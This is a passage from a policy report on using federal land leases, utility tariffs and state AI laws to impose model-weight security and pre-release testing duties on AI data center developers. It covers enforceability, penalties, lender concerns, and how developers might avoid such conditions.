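| Texas Senate Bill 6 | Large electricity customers in ERCOT | 75 megawatts | Disclosure and emergency curtailment | In force; main connection rule adopted September 2026 |
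| AEP Ohio tariff | New and expanding data centers | More than 25 megawatts | Minimum payments and collateral | In force; dispute taken to the Ohio Supreme Court |
| SB 53 | Frontier AI developers | 10^26 operations of training; most duties also require revenue above $500 million | Published safety framework and incident reports | In force since January 2026 |
| RAISE Act | Frontier AI developers | Largely the same as SB 53 | Similar to SB 53, with reports of safety incidents within 72 hours | Takes effect January 1, 2027 |

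Under SB 53, a large developer must publish and follow a framework that explains, among other things, how it protects unreleased model weights. The developer chooses the measures, so it could comply even if its security were well below what a federal lease might require. Before releasing a new frontier model, it must also publish a report that includes a summary of its risk assessments, but it doesn't have to let a government body test the model.

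SB 53 requires companies to report critical safety incidents, but the theft of model weights counts as one only if it results in death or bodily injury. If a foreign intelligence service copied a company's best model, the company might not have to tell California. The break-in reports suggested earlier as a site condition would fill part of this gap.

SB 53's threshold is also a problem. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 fell below it, so the law's duties for individual frontier models may not cover them. The developer is still covered if it has trained even one model above the threshold, but a new company that reached the frontier more efficiently might not be covered at all.

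SB 53's fines, which are capped at $1 million per violation, are small compared with the cost of waiting for power. If a delay costs a developer $200 million a month, it costs $1 million in less than four hours. A state could combine the two approaches by giving its data center tax exemption only to developers that comply with a law like SB 53. That would add a much larger financial incentive without asking a utility commission to write AI rules.

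### Federal preemption

In December 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to create a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and told advisers to draft a bill that would override many of them. An executive order can't repeal a state law, so SB 53 and the RAISE Act stand unless a court strikes them down or Congress overrides them. An earlier attempt in Congress failed in July 2025, when the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a proposed moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill.

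Trump's order told the drafters not to override state laws on data center infrastructure, except through general permitting reforms. If Congress protected those laws in the same way, minimum payments and curtailment duties would probably survive. A tariff that required model testing would be much less likely to survive, because a court could reasonably treat it as an AI law even though it appears in an electricity contract. Rules on guards, shielding and break-ins at the site would have a better chance of surviving than a testing requirement.

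### Competition and expertise

States compete for data centers. Axios' *Gov. Greg Abbott calls for broad data center rules* (2026) described Texas as one of the friendliest states for them, with one of the most generous tax incentives. A state that required a $600 million security program would have to connect a one-gigawatt campus about three months sooner than its rivals, or offer an equally valuable tax break, to stay competitive.

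Competition for investment hasn't stopped Ohio and Virginia from imposing costly payment terms, or Texas from halting projects, but those states' own voters benefit from lower bills. A state that requires data centers to protect AI models from theft bears the whole risk of losing the investment, while the benefits go to people everywhere. A law like SB 53 avoids much of this problem because a developer gains nothing by building its next data center in another state.

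Commissions also know little about AI. Their staff are mostly lawyers, economists and engineers who specialize in utilities. Texas regulators are still asking for basic tools such as a register of data centers and the right to contact them directly in an emergency, since ERCOT now has to go through the utility. A commission could check that a company holds a certificate from CAISI or a private auditor, but it would have to trust whoever issued it.

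### Why states want to keep retail connections

State regulators want states to keep control over retail customers' grid connections. The National Association of Regulatory Utility Commissioners, which represents them, told FERC in April 2026 that federal regulation would make it harder for states to respond quickly to local problems and keep service affordable for other customers. Mark Christie, a former FERC chairman, warned that federal control could raise retail costs, according to the Washington Examiner's *Regulators order transmission rules overhaul to support data center boom* (2026).

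Their argument about speed has some support. American Action Forum estimates that a national FERC rule would have taken two to five years, whereas Ohio approved the AEP tariff about 14 months after the utility applied. Local knowledge also matters, because a minimum payment that suits a crowded grid in Ohio might needlessly deter investment where there is spare capacity.

The argument is much weaker for AI security, because a stolen model is equally valuable whichever state's grid powered it, and a developer with campuses in five states would gain little from five different security standards. States could keep control of rates and connections while adopting one national standard for protecting model weights, much as they already rely on national codes for electrical wiring.

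## Would safety terms in leases and power contracts be enforceable?

A federal agency could probably enforce a duty to protect model weights on land it leases out if the lease defines the duty precisely and sets a penalty that officials would be willing to impose. A duty to let CAISI test models is harder to enforce, because the company that trains them may have no contract with the government. Both duties would be harder to enforce through power contracts, because a utility has no reason of its own to check whether a customer complies.

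### What the leasing laws allow

An agency can lease out federal land only if a statute allows it. The Energy Department relies mainly on section 161(g) of the Atomic Energy Act, which its *Request for Information on Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure on DOE Lands* (2025) cites as a basis for leasing land to AI companies. Section 161(g), in *Title 42* of the U.S. Code, lets the department "sell, lease, grant, and dispose of" property but sets no standard for the terms.

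The department therefore has a lot of freedom to negotiate but no explicit basis for duties about AI models. A tenant that wanted to escape a safety term could argue that lease terms must serve the purposes of the act. The act refers repeatedly to the "common defense and security", so a duty to protect model weights from foreign spies should survive that argument, as should a duty to test whether a model helps people build nuclear weapons. A duty to test how a chatbot treats teenagers probably wouldn't survive it.

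The Hall Amendment, also in the U.S. Code's *Title 42*, is a firmer basis. It lets the Energy Secretary set whatever terms he considers appropriate "to promote national security or the public interest". But it covers only unneeded property at sites the department is closing or reconfiguring. Paducah is one such site, according to Perkins Coie, and leases there come under both laws.

Section 2667 of Title 10 of the U.S. Code authorizes military leases under a similar standard. By default, these leases last no more than five years and the military can revoke them at any time. The Secretary can drop either condition if he or she decides that this would promote national defense or the public interest. Secretaries evidently expect to do so for data centers, because recent Army solicitations offer terms of up to 50 years (Doran, Morton and colleagues, 2026, *Legal and Regulatory Considerations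 for Data Center Development on Federal Land*). The U.S. Air Force has also invited developers to look at three bases in Alaska.

Courts might read "public interest" in these laws as narrowly as the Supreme Court did in its 1976 decision on power regulators. That risk is smaller here because both laws name national security or defense as a separate ground, both leave the judgment to the Secretary, and the government is acting as a landowner.

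Rights of way on public land are a much poorer fit for AI safety terms. They cover power lines, pipelines, roads and the like, so they matter more for a campus's connections than for its buildings. Under *Title 43* of the U.S. Code, their terms can protect the environment, nearby people and property, and the public interest "in the lands" concerned, but a duty to test an AI model has nothing to do with the land.

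| Law | Land it covers | Length | Support for duties about AI models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic Energy Act, section 161(g) | Energy Department land | Whatever the lease sets | Decent for security, arguable for testing |
| Hall Amendment | Energy Department sites that are closing or changing use | 10 years, with a longer renewal option if the Secretary justifies it | Good for security and for national-security testing |
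| 10 U.S.C. 2667 | Military land not needed for the time being | Five years, unless the Secretary justifies more | Good for security and for national-security testing |
| Public-land rights of way | Mostly Interior Department land | Whatever the grant sets | Poor |

The government can also be a customer of the data centers on its land. The data centers planned for Air Force bases would mainly serve commercial users, and any Air Force unit that wanted computing there would sign a separate agreement, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Frequently Asked Questions*. Doran and colleagues list cybersecurity certification, incident reporting and audit rights among the usual terms of federal purchase contracts. An Air Force customer could therefore impose some security and reporting obligations on the operator, but only while it kept buying.

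### A refused evaluation

Suppose the Energy Department leases a site to a property company, which builds a one-gigawatt campus. A cloud firm rents the campus and runs it. An AI developer buys computing from the cloud firm and trains a frontier model there. The lease requires that CAISI be able to test any such model before its release. CAISI asks for access, and the developer refuses.

| Contract | Who signed it | What it says about testing |
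|---|---|---|
| Ground lease | Department and property company | CAISI must be able to test models before release |
| Building lease | Property company and cloud firm | Nothing |
| Computing contract | Cloud firm and developer | Nothing |

Only the property company has broken a contract, and it has never had access to the model. The developer can release the model the next day. The department could claim damages from the property company, but that company may own very little. For example, the tenant in Law Insider's *Ground Lease Agreement*, which covers about 5,769 acres in Texas for a data center project, is a subsidiary of the energy company Fermi. A landlord that wants to collect from a subsidiary needs a guarantee from the subsidiary's parent company.

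A flow-down clause would close the gap. The Department of Energy's list of possible clauses for Oak Ridge includes one, though it concerns kickbacks. The tenant must put the clause into all its subcontracts, including the requirement that subcontractors do the same. Without that requirement, the duty would extend no further than the tenant's direct subcontractors.

The Oak Ridge clause would still fail in this example because it defines a subcontract as an agreement to *obtain* supplies, equipment or services, and the cloud firm and the developer are customers. A copy that changed only the clause's subject matter would bind construction contractors but not the company that trains the model.

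A better clause would cover anyone who uses the site's chips, perhaps above a threshold of 10 megawatts' worth to exclude small customers. It should also give the department a direct right to enforce the duty against the developer. The simplest way to do this is for the developer to sign a short agreement with the department before its first training run.

### Notice, cure, damages and termination

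Suppose all three companies have accepted the duty. CAISI could easily prove that a developer refused, because it would have the developer's reply. Proving a breach would be harder if the developer never mentioned the model, so the lease also needs to require advance notice of new models. The department already asks for similar notices about foreign influence. Its possible clauses for Oak Ridge require advance notice of new board members, new debts to lenders in certain countries, and equipment changes that would give a company from one of those countries remote access. Planned model releases could be added to that list.

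Once CAISI reports the refusal, the department would normally go through four stages:

1. **Notice.** It writes to all three companies and their lenders, naming the model and the broken term.
2. **Cure.** The companies get time to fix the breach, say 30 days. The developer can give CAISI access, or the cloud firm can suspend the developer's account. On public land, the law itself requires a reasonable time to fix a breach, according to PolicyRisk's *Title 43, §1766*. At Oak Ridge, the department left the grounds for termination to the final lease, so a tenant there would have to negotiate its cure period.
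3. **Damages.** The department claims money for the breach. Proving a loss would be difficult, because a missed test costs the government nothing measurable unless the model later does harm. The lease should therefore set a sum in advance. Courts generally enforce such a sum if it was a reasonable estimate of the harm, but not if its purpose is to punish.
4. **Termination.** If nothing else works, the department ends the lease.

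The agreed sum has to exceed what the developer gains by breaking the term. Suppose skipping a 30-day test earns the developer $100 million. At $1 million a day, the agreed sum would come to $30 million, so the developer would do better to release the model and pay. To deter it, the sum would have to exceed about $3.3 million a day, or $4.2 million if the developer sees a 20% chance of never having to pay. The government might find it hard to defend that much as an estimate of its losses. It could cite the cost of testing the model in a hurry after release and of warning hospitals and grid operators, but that might not add up to $4.2 million a day.

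Terminating a lease would mostly hurt the property company that holds it, rather than the AI developer the safety terms are aimed at. At Oak Ridge, the property company would have to clear the site, unless the government decided to keep the buildings without paying for them. Either way, it would lose its campus, while the developer would keep its model weights and rent computing elsewhere.

### A vague term and a measurable one

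Much of the trouble in the stages above depends on the wording. A vague evaluation term might read:

> The tenant will cooperate in good faith with appropriate government evaluations of advanced AI models.

A measurable version might read:

> At least 30 days before releasing a covered model, the developer will give CAISI working access to it, including a version without safeguards. A covered model is one that the developer trained or ran at the site and that took more than 10^25 operations to train. The developer will pay $5 million for each of those 30 days on which CAISI lacked access. If the developer has not given access within 30 days of a written notice, the cloud firm will stop running the developer's jobs.

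Suppose the developer gives CAISI access to the model, with safeguards removed, three days before release. Under the vague term, the developer can say that it cooperated, and a judge has to decide whether three days was "appropriate". The developer would be 27 days late under the measurable term and owe $135 million.

The measurable term has weaknesses too. A developer could meet the deadline but provide a slow connection and unhelpful staff, leaving the parties to argue about what "working access" means. The 10^25 threshold will also go out of date. It is a tenth of the one in California's SB 53, which already misses many frontier models, but even 10^25 may be too high in a few years. A vague term can cover a risk nobody foresaw, but only if an official is willing to argue the point in court.

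The best approach is probably to fix the deadlines and payments in the lease and have a named body, such as CAISI, update the threshold every year within agreed limits. The limits matter because a tenant would be reluctant to sign a 30-year lease that let an agency rewrite its duties at will.

### Which remedies would officials use?

A developer can guess that officials would almost never cut off a data center campus over a missed safety test. A one-gigawatt campus that costs about $14 billion a year loses roughly $38 million for each day it stands idle. Cutting it off would also interrupt service to customers who had nothing to do with the breach, possibly including federal agencies. The officials making the decision may also have spent years getting the campus built.

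How well a penalty deters therefore depends on its size multiplied by the chance that officials will use it. If termination would destroy $56 billion of investment but has a 0.1% chance of happening, its expected cost is $56 million. A $100 million payment with an 80% chance of being collected has an expected cost of $80 million, so it is the stronger deterrent.

| Remedy | Cost to the company | Would officials use it? | Main weakness |
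|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed payment, backed by a bond or bank guarantee | Whatever the lease sets | Probably | A rich developer may treat it as a fee |
| Holding back the next 250 megawatts | About $60 million a month | Probably, while the campus is growing | Nothing is left to hold back once the campus is complete |
| Refusing expansion or renewal | Depends on the company's plans | Fairly likely | May be many years away |
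| Suspending the developer's account | Loss of the site's computing | Possibly | The developer can move its work elsewhere |
| Barring the company from federal contracts | Loss of federal sales | Only for serious breaches | Agencies may depend on its products |
| Ending the lease or cutting the power | Up to the whole investment | Very unlikely | Hurts companies and customers that did nothing wrong |

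The department already plans to require a bond at Oak Ridge, but only to pay for demolition and restoration. A separate safety bond would be fairly cheap. A $500 million guarantee would cost $5 million a year at an annual fee of 1%. The department could collect from the bank without first winning a lawsuit.

Staged capacity also fits how the government leases land. The National Nuclear Security Administration is negotiating a phased lease at Savannah River. According to Holland & Knight (2025), the department expects separate periods at Idaho for development, construction and at least ten years of operation, followed by a formal review before any renewal. The department could bar a tenant from entering the next period until an inspector had approved the building's security. This would work well for walls, cables and entrances, but less well for model testing, because the developer may not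 have trained anything at the site until most of the campus is open.

Lying about compliance can be riskier for a company than breaching a safety term. Doran and colleagues warn that inaccurate statements to the government can lead to suspension from federal contracting and liability under the False Claims Act, a federal anti-fraud law. The act applies less clearly to a land lease than to a purchase contract, because the tenant is paying the government. But it also covers lying to avoid paying the government money owed, so a tenant that falsely certified a test to escape a $135 million charge might face damages of up to three times that amount.

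### What lenders object to

Most developers would borrow much of the cost of a $56 billion campus, and the lenders would want the lease as collateral. If the department ended the lease, the lenders would be left with a claim on buildings that stand on someone else's land. Lenders therefore usually ask for their own notice of any breach, extra time to fix it, and the right to bring in a new tenant.

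These protections work well for unpaid rent, since a bank can pay it. But a bank can't make an AI developer hand over a model. The lease should therefore give lenders a cure they can carry out, such as having the cloud firm remove the developer from the site.

Without that, the termination clause would raise the cost of borrowing. Suppose a project borrows $40 billion and lenders charge an extra half a percentage point because of the clause. The extra interest is $200 million a year, which over three years equals the cost of the $600 million security program used as an example in earlier sections. Lenders would presumably charge much less for a clause whose worst outcome was a fixed payment.

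By default, the military can revoke a lease at any time, which makes a project even harder to finance. But the Secretary can give up that right, so the military can use it in bargaining. It could drop the general right to revoke and keep a narrow right to act on serious security breaches, with notice and time to cure. Lenders should prefer that to the default.

At Oak Ridge, the tenant can't pledge the lease or the project's cash flows to a lender without the department's written approval. When the tenant asks for approval, the department could agree with the lenders on what happens after a safety breach.

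The department can also lend money through its Loan Programs Office, which can cover up to 80% of an energy project's eligible costs for up to 30 years and pays out once the borrower meets agreed conditions. It could withhold a payment over a security breach, a much milder step than ending the lease. Although the loans are for power plants and grid equipment rather than AI chips, a campus can't open without power.

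However, the law limits a project's ability to combine a loan with other federal help. A project on leased federal land qualifies for an exception if it pays fair market rent in cash. The Hall Amendment lets the department charge less than market rent and accept protection of the property as part of the payment, but a tenant that took a discount in return for better security might become ineligible for a loan.

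### When the duty is in a power contract

If the same duty were in a power contract, the utility would have to enforce it. The utility earns money by selling the customer electricity, so it would have little reason to look for breaches. If it did try to disconnect a campus, the customer could ask the state commission to intervene, and the case might take longer than the test the developer had skipped would have taken.

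Regulation has one advantage over a lease. A utility generally has to apply its tariff as filed and can't quietly excuse a favored customer, while the Energy Department and a tenant can amend their lease whenever both agree.

A commission can also change a tariff for existing customers after a hearing. It could raise a security standard as attackers improve, without needing each data center's consent. A later commission could lower the standard the same way, so a duty in a tariff is easier to update than one in a lease but less likely to last.

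Fixed payments would be more practical than disconnection here too. Under AEP Ohio's tariff, data centers already post collateral against their minimum bills. If state law allowed it, a utility could hold extra collateral and draw on it when CAISI certified a breach. The utility would not have to judge AI safety itself, and lenders know how to price collateral.

The Energy Department could avoid the utility only in small cases. Section 161(r) of the Atomic Energy Act lets the department sell electricity near its own communities if no other local source is available, but it allows only minor expansions to do so, which wouldn't be enough to power a gigawatt campus.

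### After a change of president

A president can revoke an executive order in a day, but leases signed under it remain binding. If a company had signed a lease containing Biden's safety terms before Trump revoked the order in July 2025, the revocation would not have canceled those terms.

The Supreme Court showed how strong this protection is in *Mobil Oil v. United States* (2000). Two oil companies had paid $156 million for leases off North Carolina. Congress then passed a law that delayed approval of their drilling plans, and the Court ordered the government to return the money because it had broken the contracts.

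A signed lease makes it harder for a later government to add duties. If a 2027 lease doesn't require evaluations, a president elected in 2028 can't simply add them, though Congress could still regulate developers directly. The lease should therefore specify from the start how security standards and testing thresholds can change.

A hostile administration could ignore a safety term more easily than cancel it. Officials could waive a deadline or never send a notice. Since *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), courts have presumed that they can't review an agency's decision not to enforce. Neighbors and rival developers usually couldn't sue to enforce the term, because they aren't parties to the lease.

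Careful drafting can make a tenant benefit less when officials fail to enforce the lease. A fine takes effect only if officials impose it, so the tenant benefits if they do nothing. A lease that releases capacity in stages can instead keep the next 250 megawatts closed until CAISI issues a certificate, so that delay hurts the tenant. An administration that wanted to help the tenant would have to issue a false certificate or openly amend the lease. It could do either, but Congress and the press could notice.

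### What the government can't demand

Under the unconstitutional-conditions doctrine, the government may not use a grant, permit or lease to make people give up constitutional rights that have little to do with what they are getting. This applies even when the government was free to withhold the benefit.

The clearest example of the limits on funding conditions is a 2013 Supreme Court case. Congress had required groups that took AIDS funding to adopt a policy opposing prostitution. The Court held that the government may decide how recipients use its money but may not use the money to control what they say outside the program.

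A security obligation at a federal site should easily survive a legal challenge, because it protects what is on the government's land and doesn't restrict what the company says. A requirement to give CAISI access to models trained at the site should probably survive too, since it resembles an inspection. A developer might argue that its models or their answers are protected speech, a question courts have not settled. Even if they are, letting an evaluator examine a model is a much smaller burden than having to change its answers.

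A condition is more vulnerable to legal challenge the less it concerns the site and the more it concerns speech. A lease that required testing of every model the company makes anywhere would be easier to challenge than one limited to models trained or run on the leased land. A demand that the model avoid criticizing the government would almost certainly fail, and a demand that the company publicly endorse the government's view of AI risk would probably fail too.

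Officials also have more freedom to set terms in a federal lease than in the county permits discussed earlier, because the company is asking to use the government's property rather than its own.

### The CHIPS Act's conditions

The CHIPS Act of 2022 is the best recent test of whether the federal government enforces conditions on a strategic industry. Companies that took its manufacturing grants had to agree to limit their expansion of chip production in China and certain other countries for ten years. They also had to avoid some joint research and technology licensing with foreign entities of concern. The Commerce Department could recover the full grant if a company broke either rule. For grants above $150 million, it also negotiated a share of unexpectedly high profits.

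The department paid the grants in installments as companies reached milestones, so it could withhold later payments instead of having to recover the whole sum. By August 2025, it had paid Intel $2.2 billion of an award of nearly $7.9 billion.

The government then gave up some of those terms when it agreed to take a stake of about 10% in Intel, funded largely by grant money it had promised but not yet paid. Intel said the deal would end the clawback and profit-sharing terms on the $2.2 billion it had already received. The department also removed project milestones from the agreement, though Intel still had to accept limits on expansion in certain countries.

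A later administration might drop a safety term from a lease if it wants something else more. A limit Congress wrote into law lasted longer than terms officials negotiated, which is a good reason to put at least the basic security obligation in a statute.

There is no well-known case of Commerce recovering a manufacturing grant because a chipmaker broke the China rules. That could mean that the threat worked, that nobody looked hard enough, or that companies had few reasons to break the rules so soon. The department did move to take back up to $7.4 billion from Natcast, a nonprofit created to run a national chip research center, but it argued that Natcast had been created unlawfully, not that it had broken a condition like those on the manufacturing grants.

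Smaller penalties have a better record. In 2024 the federal committee that reviews foreign investments disclosed a $60 million penalty against T-Mobile, which had signed a national security agreement as part of its merger with Sprint. The company had failed to prevent unauthorized access to sensitive data and had not reported some incidents promptly. A data center lease could contain very similar security and reporting duties. But Congress had explicitly authorized the committee to impose penalties, whereas an agency acting as landlord would mostly have to rely on sums written into the lease.

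The government has also enforced cybersecurity standards against its contractors. In 2025, Raytheon and the buyer of one of its businesses paid $8.4 million to settle claims that Raytheon had not met required standards on a system it used for defense work. A former Raytheon engineering director brought the case under the False Claims Act, which lets whistleblowers sue on the government's behalf and keep part of any money recovered. The Justice Department can ask a court to dismiss such a suit, but a whistleblower can sue even if the agency never looked for breaches.

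## How easily could developers avoid the conditions?

A lease binds only the companies that sign it. A developer that dislikes the safety terms can build on private land, generate its own power, move abroad or train its models in existing data centers. All of these are legal, and private land and on-site power are already normal practice.

### Private land

The Energy Department has found developers for three sites of known size, which together would have 12.8 gigawatts of capacity: Portsmouth (10), Paducah (1.8) and Savannah River (1). Thomas estimates in *Bypassing the Grid* that data centers planning to generate their own power have about 90 gigawatts of capacity, more than 25% of all planned US data center capacity. Planned US capacity is therefore at most about 360 gigawatts, and federal sites would have roughly 4% of it. If AI accounts for only half of planned capacity, the federal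 share of AI capacity would be about 7%.

Even 4% may be too high, because more than three-quarters of the federal total comes from the plan for Portsmouth. A stricter list, Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), includes a planned data center only if construction has started and the project has a significant chance of completion. None of the five largest data centers on that list is at an announced federal site. The largest, Microsoft's Fairwater campus in Wisconsin, should have about 2.3 gigawatts of computing equipment by 2028.

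Military bases could raise the federal share, but only to about 5% if they eventually provided another 5 gigawatts. *Map shows Army bases proposed for data center projects* (Cook, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the Army offered land at nine bases on 25-year leases, with proposals due by January 18, 2027. The Army will reject any bid for a data center without a power plant, so a developer can't use these bases to avoid the cost of generation. It had already picked the investment firm Carlyle for Fort Bliss in Texas and the data center company CyrusOne for Dugway Proving Ground in Utah. Both projects look fairly small, at about $2 billion each, according to a Financial Times figure cited in *以土地换算力* (李).

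Choosing private land adds very little to the cost of a project. Project Jupiter, a campus on 1,400 acres in New Mexico, could cost up to $165 billion, according to The Next Web (2026). Even at $100,000 an acre, the land would account for less than 0.1% of that.

Federal land isn't clearly better for power either. RAND's *Evaluating Potential Artificial Intelligence Energy Capacity at Different Data Center Sites* (2026) compared 17 Energy Department sites with two private data centers and three retired power plants, and found that most had moderate potential. One of the three top-ranked sites was private (Stargate in Texas), and none of the three was among the four sites that the department chose in July 2025.

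The larger drawback of private land is that zoning and local opposition can delay a developer. In an August 2026 poll that Cook cites, about three in five US adults opposed new data centers in their area, up sharply from around four months earlier. If more counties stop approving projects, federal land that is exempt from zoning will become more valuable, and the government could ask for more in return.

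### On-site generation

Many developers no longer wait for a utility to supply their power. Holbrook, Boswall and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026), in *What is So Hard About Behind-The-Meter Power For Datacenters*, count 75 gigawatts of binding equipment orders for on-site power at AI data centers, including about 20 gigawatts ordered in the second quarter of 2026. Far less is running so far, and they expect on-site plants to power about 3 gigawatts of US computing equipment by the end of the year.

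Thomas expects a similar amount, then 5 to 13 gigawatts by the end of 2027, depending on how many projects slip. These analysts sell data about the market, so they have some interest in making it look important. But BloombergNEF also found a large gap between planned and working plants, with 2 gigawatts of on-site gas operating worldwide in March and about 114 gigawatts planned (Bloomberg's *Data Centers Plan to Boost On-Site Gas Power 57-Fold, BNEF Says* (2026)).

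The companies that safety obligations mainly target are among the most active in securing on-site power. OpenAI and Anthropic have signed leases for more than 10 gigawatts of it, according to Thomas. In September, OpenAI was about to open a campus in Shackelford County, Texas, with 1.4 gigawatts of computing equipment, more than 500 gas engines and no grid connection.

Delivery times for generating equipment depend on the type. Turbine makers are still sold out past 2030, but a developer can buy another buyer's delivery slot and get a turbine within a couple of years. In one such deal, the buyer paid 16% above the original price, or 46% above it with all costs included. Other developers buy smaller gas engines or fuel cells, whose makers are expanding faster. Caterpillar, for example, is raising its output of large engines to almost three times the 2024 level.

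A plant for one gigawatt of computing equipment costs about $5 billion. Holbrook and colleagues put an AI developer's revenue at $100 billion per gigawatt per year, enough to earn that back in 20 days. Thomas uses $10 billion to $12 billion, so earning it back would take five or six months. The higher figure is probably what a developer earns from selling access to its models, and the lower one what a data center earns from renting out its chips. Either payback period is short compared with the wait of four to seven years for a grid connection in Northern Virginia.

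### The permits that remain

An on-site plant avoids the utility's queue, but it still needs an air permit and usually a gas pipeline. Air regulators look at a plant's "potential to emit", the pollution it would produce if it ran at full power all year. A simple gas turbine plant faces a full review under federal rules, which can add years, if that figure exceeds 250 tons of nitrogen oxides or another pollutant. At the emissions rate Holbrook and colleagues use as an example, a plant reaches that threshold at about 259 megawatts, so a gigawatt campus would exceed it several times over.

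Developers can shorten the process by choosing the right state. xAI built its Colossus 2 data center in Memphis, Tennessee, but put the power plant just across the border in Mississippi, which let the turbines run for up to 12 months without an air permit. Opponents are challenging that decision in federal court. Texas authorized a proposed 560-megawatt fuel-cell plant in less than four weeks, for a $900 fee.

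These permits let governments delay a campus but give them little power to impose duties about AI. Air regulators have authority over pollution. FERC approves interstate gas pipelines, but the Supreme Court's 1976 decision covered the gas act as well as the power act, so FERC could hardly make its approval of a pipeline depend on model testing. In Texas, developers can also avoid FERC approval by building a pipeline that stays within the state.

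Project Jupiter shows how slow this route can still be. As the tenant, Oracle will host AI infrastructure there for OpenAI. The developers first planned to use gas turbines but withdrew their air-permit applications in April 2026, after 7,155 public comments and a decision to hold a hearing. Oracle (2026) announced up to 2.45 gigawatts of fuel cells instead. Holbrook and colleagues estimate that the new design would emit about 92% less nitrogen oxide than the old one.

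The fuel cells still need gas, and New Mexico's land commissioner has twice refused to let the pipeline cross state trust land. The federal Bureau of Land Management approved most of the route after a 14-day review instead of the usual year, according to Kiowa County Press' *BLM fast-tracks ‘Green Chile’ pipeline construction review for New Mexico data center*. FERC must also approve the pipeline, and the state's attorney general has called FERC's review "inadequate" (Bowling, 2026, *New Mexico AG challenges federal commission’s review*).

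The new air permit was also delayed. The New Mexico Supreme Court halted the permit process in August and let it resume on September 17 (Salas (2026), in *NM Supreme Court lifts stay on Project Jupiter permit*). By early November, the developers and the state were asking to postpone the permit hearing, and the finished buildings had no power (Gentin (2026), in *State, developers ask to delay public hearing on Project Jupiter*).

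The pipeline company had promised gas by August 15, 2026, but Holbrook and colleagues now expect it in April or May 2027. At the $200 million a month used in earlier examples, an eight-month delay costs $1.6 billion per gigawatt, much more than a $600 million security program. A developer facing that delay would have good reason to accept a security obligation in exchange for faster approval. But the Bureau of Land Management shortened its review by more than 11 months without asking for one, and right-of-way law would have given it little basis to ask.

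### Building abroad

Gulf states offer AI companies cheap fuel and sovereign wealth funds that can pay for construction up front, according to the Institute for Progress. The fuel matters less than the money because electricity is a small part of an AI data center's cost.

A developer that moves there may need a US license for its chips and risks losing access to them if the US government tightens the rules. The Institute adds that the United States has the best engineers for data centers of this size, and that US intelligence agencies make theft less likely to succeed. A company that left to avoid a security obligation might therefore have to spend more to get the same protection.

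A company that moves abroad may still be subject to US law. Under the nationality principle in international law, a country can regulate its own companies' conduct in other countries. In *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute*, Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2025) estimated how much computing capacity abroad the United States could regulate this way. They searched public sources for existing and planned data center projects outside the United States, found 775 in 123 countries, and recorded who operated each one. They used investment value as a rough measure of computing capacity.

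| Operator | Share of all projects | Share of all investment | Share of AI projects | Share of AI investment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US company | 18% | 48% | 27% | 56% |
| Chinese company | 8% | 5% | 6% | 0% |
| Not identified | 53% | 36% | 48% | 25% |

Domestic companies and operators from other countries make up the rest. Among projects with an identified operator, those run by US companies account for about three-quarters of the investment, both overall and for AI. The true share could be quite different, because the unidentified operators may not resemble the known ones and public sources probably undercount Chinese projects. The data also end in the third quarter of 2024, so they exclude two years of rapid construction in the Gulf and elsewhere.

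Jurisdiction over foreign data centers doesn't guarantee control over them, because the host country can make its own demands. Richardson and colleagues note that the outcome depends on enforcement power and whether the company cooperates. Still, an American cloud company could keep records of large training runs at its foreign data centers and report them to the US government.

A condition in a US lease or power contract wouldn't normally create that duty, because it covers only that site. Congress would have to impose the duty on the company directly.

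### Existing sites and size thresholds

A developer may not need a new site. Epoch AI tracks 99 AI data centers, most of them in the United States, with a combined 15.7 gigawatts of computing equipment. That is about 350 times the earlier high estimate of 45 megawatts for a 10^26-operation training run. The worldwide total is probably around twice as large, because Epoch AI's *AI data centers* put its coverage in September at 44% of the world's AI computing.

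These data centers are already busy, but a company that opens a new campus can serve customers from there and train its models in an old building. If the safety terms cover only models trained at the new site, the company can avoid them with almost no difficulty. Biden's lease terms would have been harder to avoid this way, because they also covered models run or stored at the site.

Existing sites could easily remain a loophole for years, although they may become less useful as training runs grow. According to Epoch AI, the size of the largest AI data center has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. At that rate, a site that is the largest when it opens will be a quarter the size of the largest one 20 months later. But its owner can install faster chips without asking for more power, and better training methods are making size less important.

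Developers can also stay just below a size threshold. In the original air-permit applications for Project Jupiter, for example, the developers divided the power supply into two plants, each just under the 250-ton threshold. One plant could have emitted 521 tons of nitrogen oxides a year, but the developers requested a legal cap of 248.9 tons. State regulators replied that a limit so close to the threshold wasn't practically enforceable, and the developers lowered both caps to 245 tons.

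The same approach could work with the 50-megawatt threshold for large loads. A developer could request two connections of 49 megawatts each, or install 80 megawatts of equipment and promise to draw only 49.

Splitting a large campus into smaller sites would be expensive. One gigawatt would take 21 sites of 49 megawatts, each with its own land, permits and staff, and connecting them for a single training run would be difficult. But a single frontier training run may fit inside one of those sites. The obvious remedy for splitting is to add up all the power that one company uses, much as air regulators can count several generators as one source of pollution.

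### When would a developer accept?

A developer should accept a condition only if complying costs less than its best alternative. As before, *C* is the cost of complying and *V* the value of each month. If the alternative costs *K* more and takes *d* months longer, the developer accepts when

*C* < *K* + *d* × *V*.

A firm that already has turbines, permits and fuel for a one-gigawatt campus has spent the money, so *K* and *d* are both close to zero. It should refuse a grid connection that comes with a $600 million security program, unless it badly needs the grid as a backup.

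Some firms might accept the conditions to get a grid connection. Holbrook and colleagues describe off-grid projects that expect to have power 99% or 99.9% of the time, and to cut their downtime by 90% once they connect to the grid. For a campus at 99%, that would save about 3.3 days of downtime a year. At the earlier figure of $38 million per idle day, the connection would be worth about $125 million a year, enough to cover the cost of the security program in about five years. For a campus already at 99.9%, the connection would be worth only about $12 million a year, so the firm should still refuse.

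Now suppose a firm has no turbines and would otherwise wait another four years for a grid connection. The government offers to connect it now if it accepts the security program. Under the table's assumptions, building its own plant would take the firm a year longer than accepting the offer.

| Choice | Extra money | Extra delay | Total cost at $200 million a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept the condition | $0.6 billion | None | $0.6 billion |
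| Build an on-site plant | $5 billion | 12 months | $7.4 billion |
| Wait for an ordinary connection | None | 48 months | $9.6 billion |

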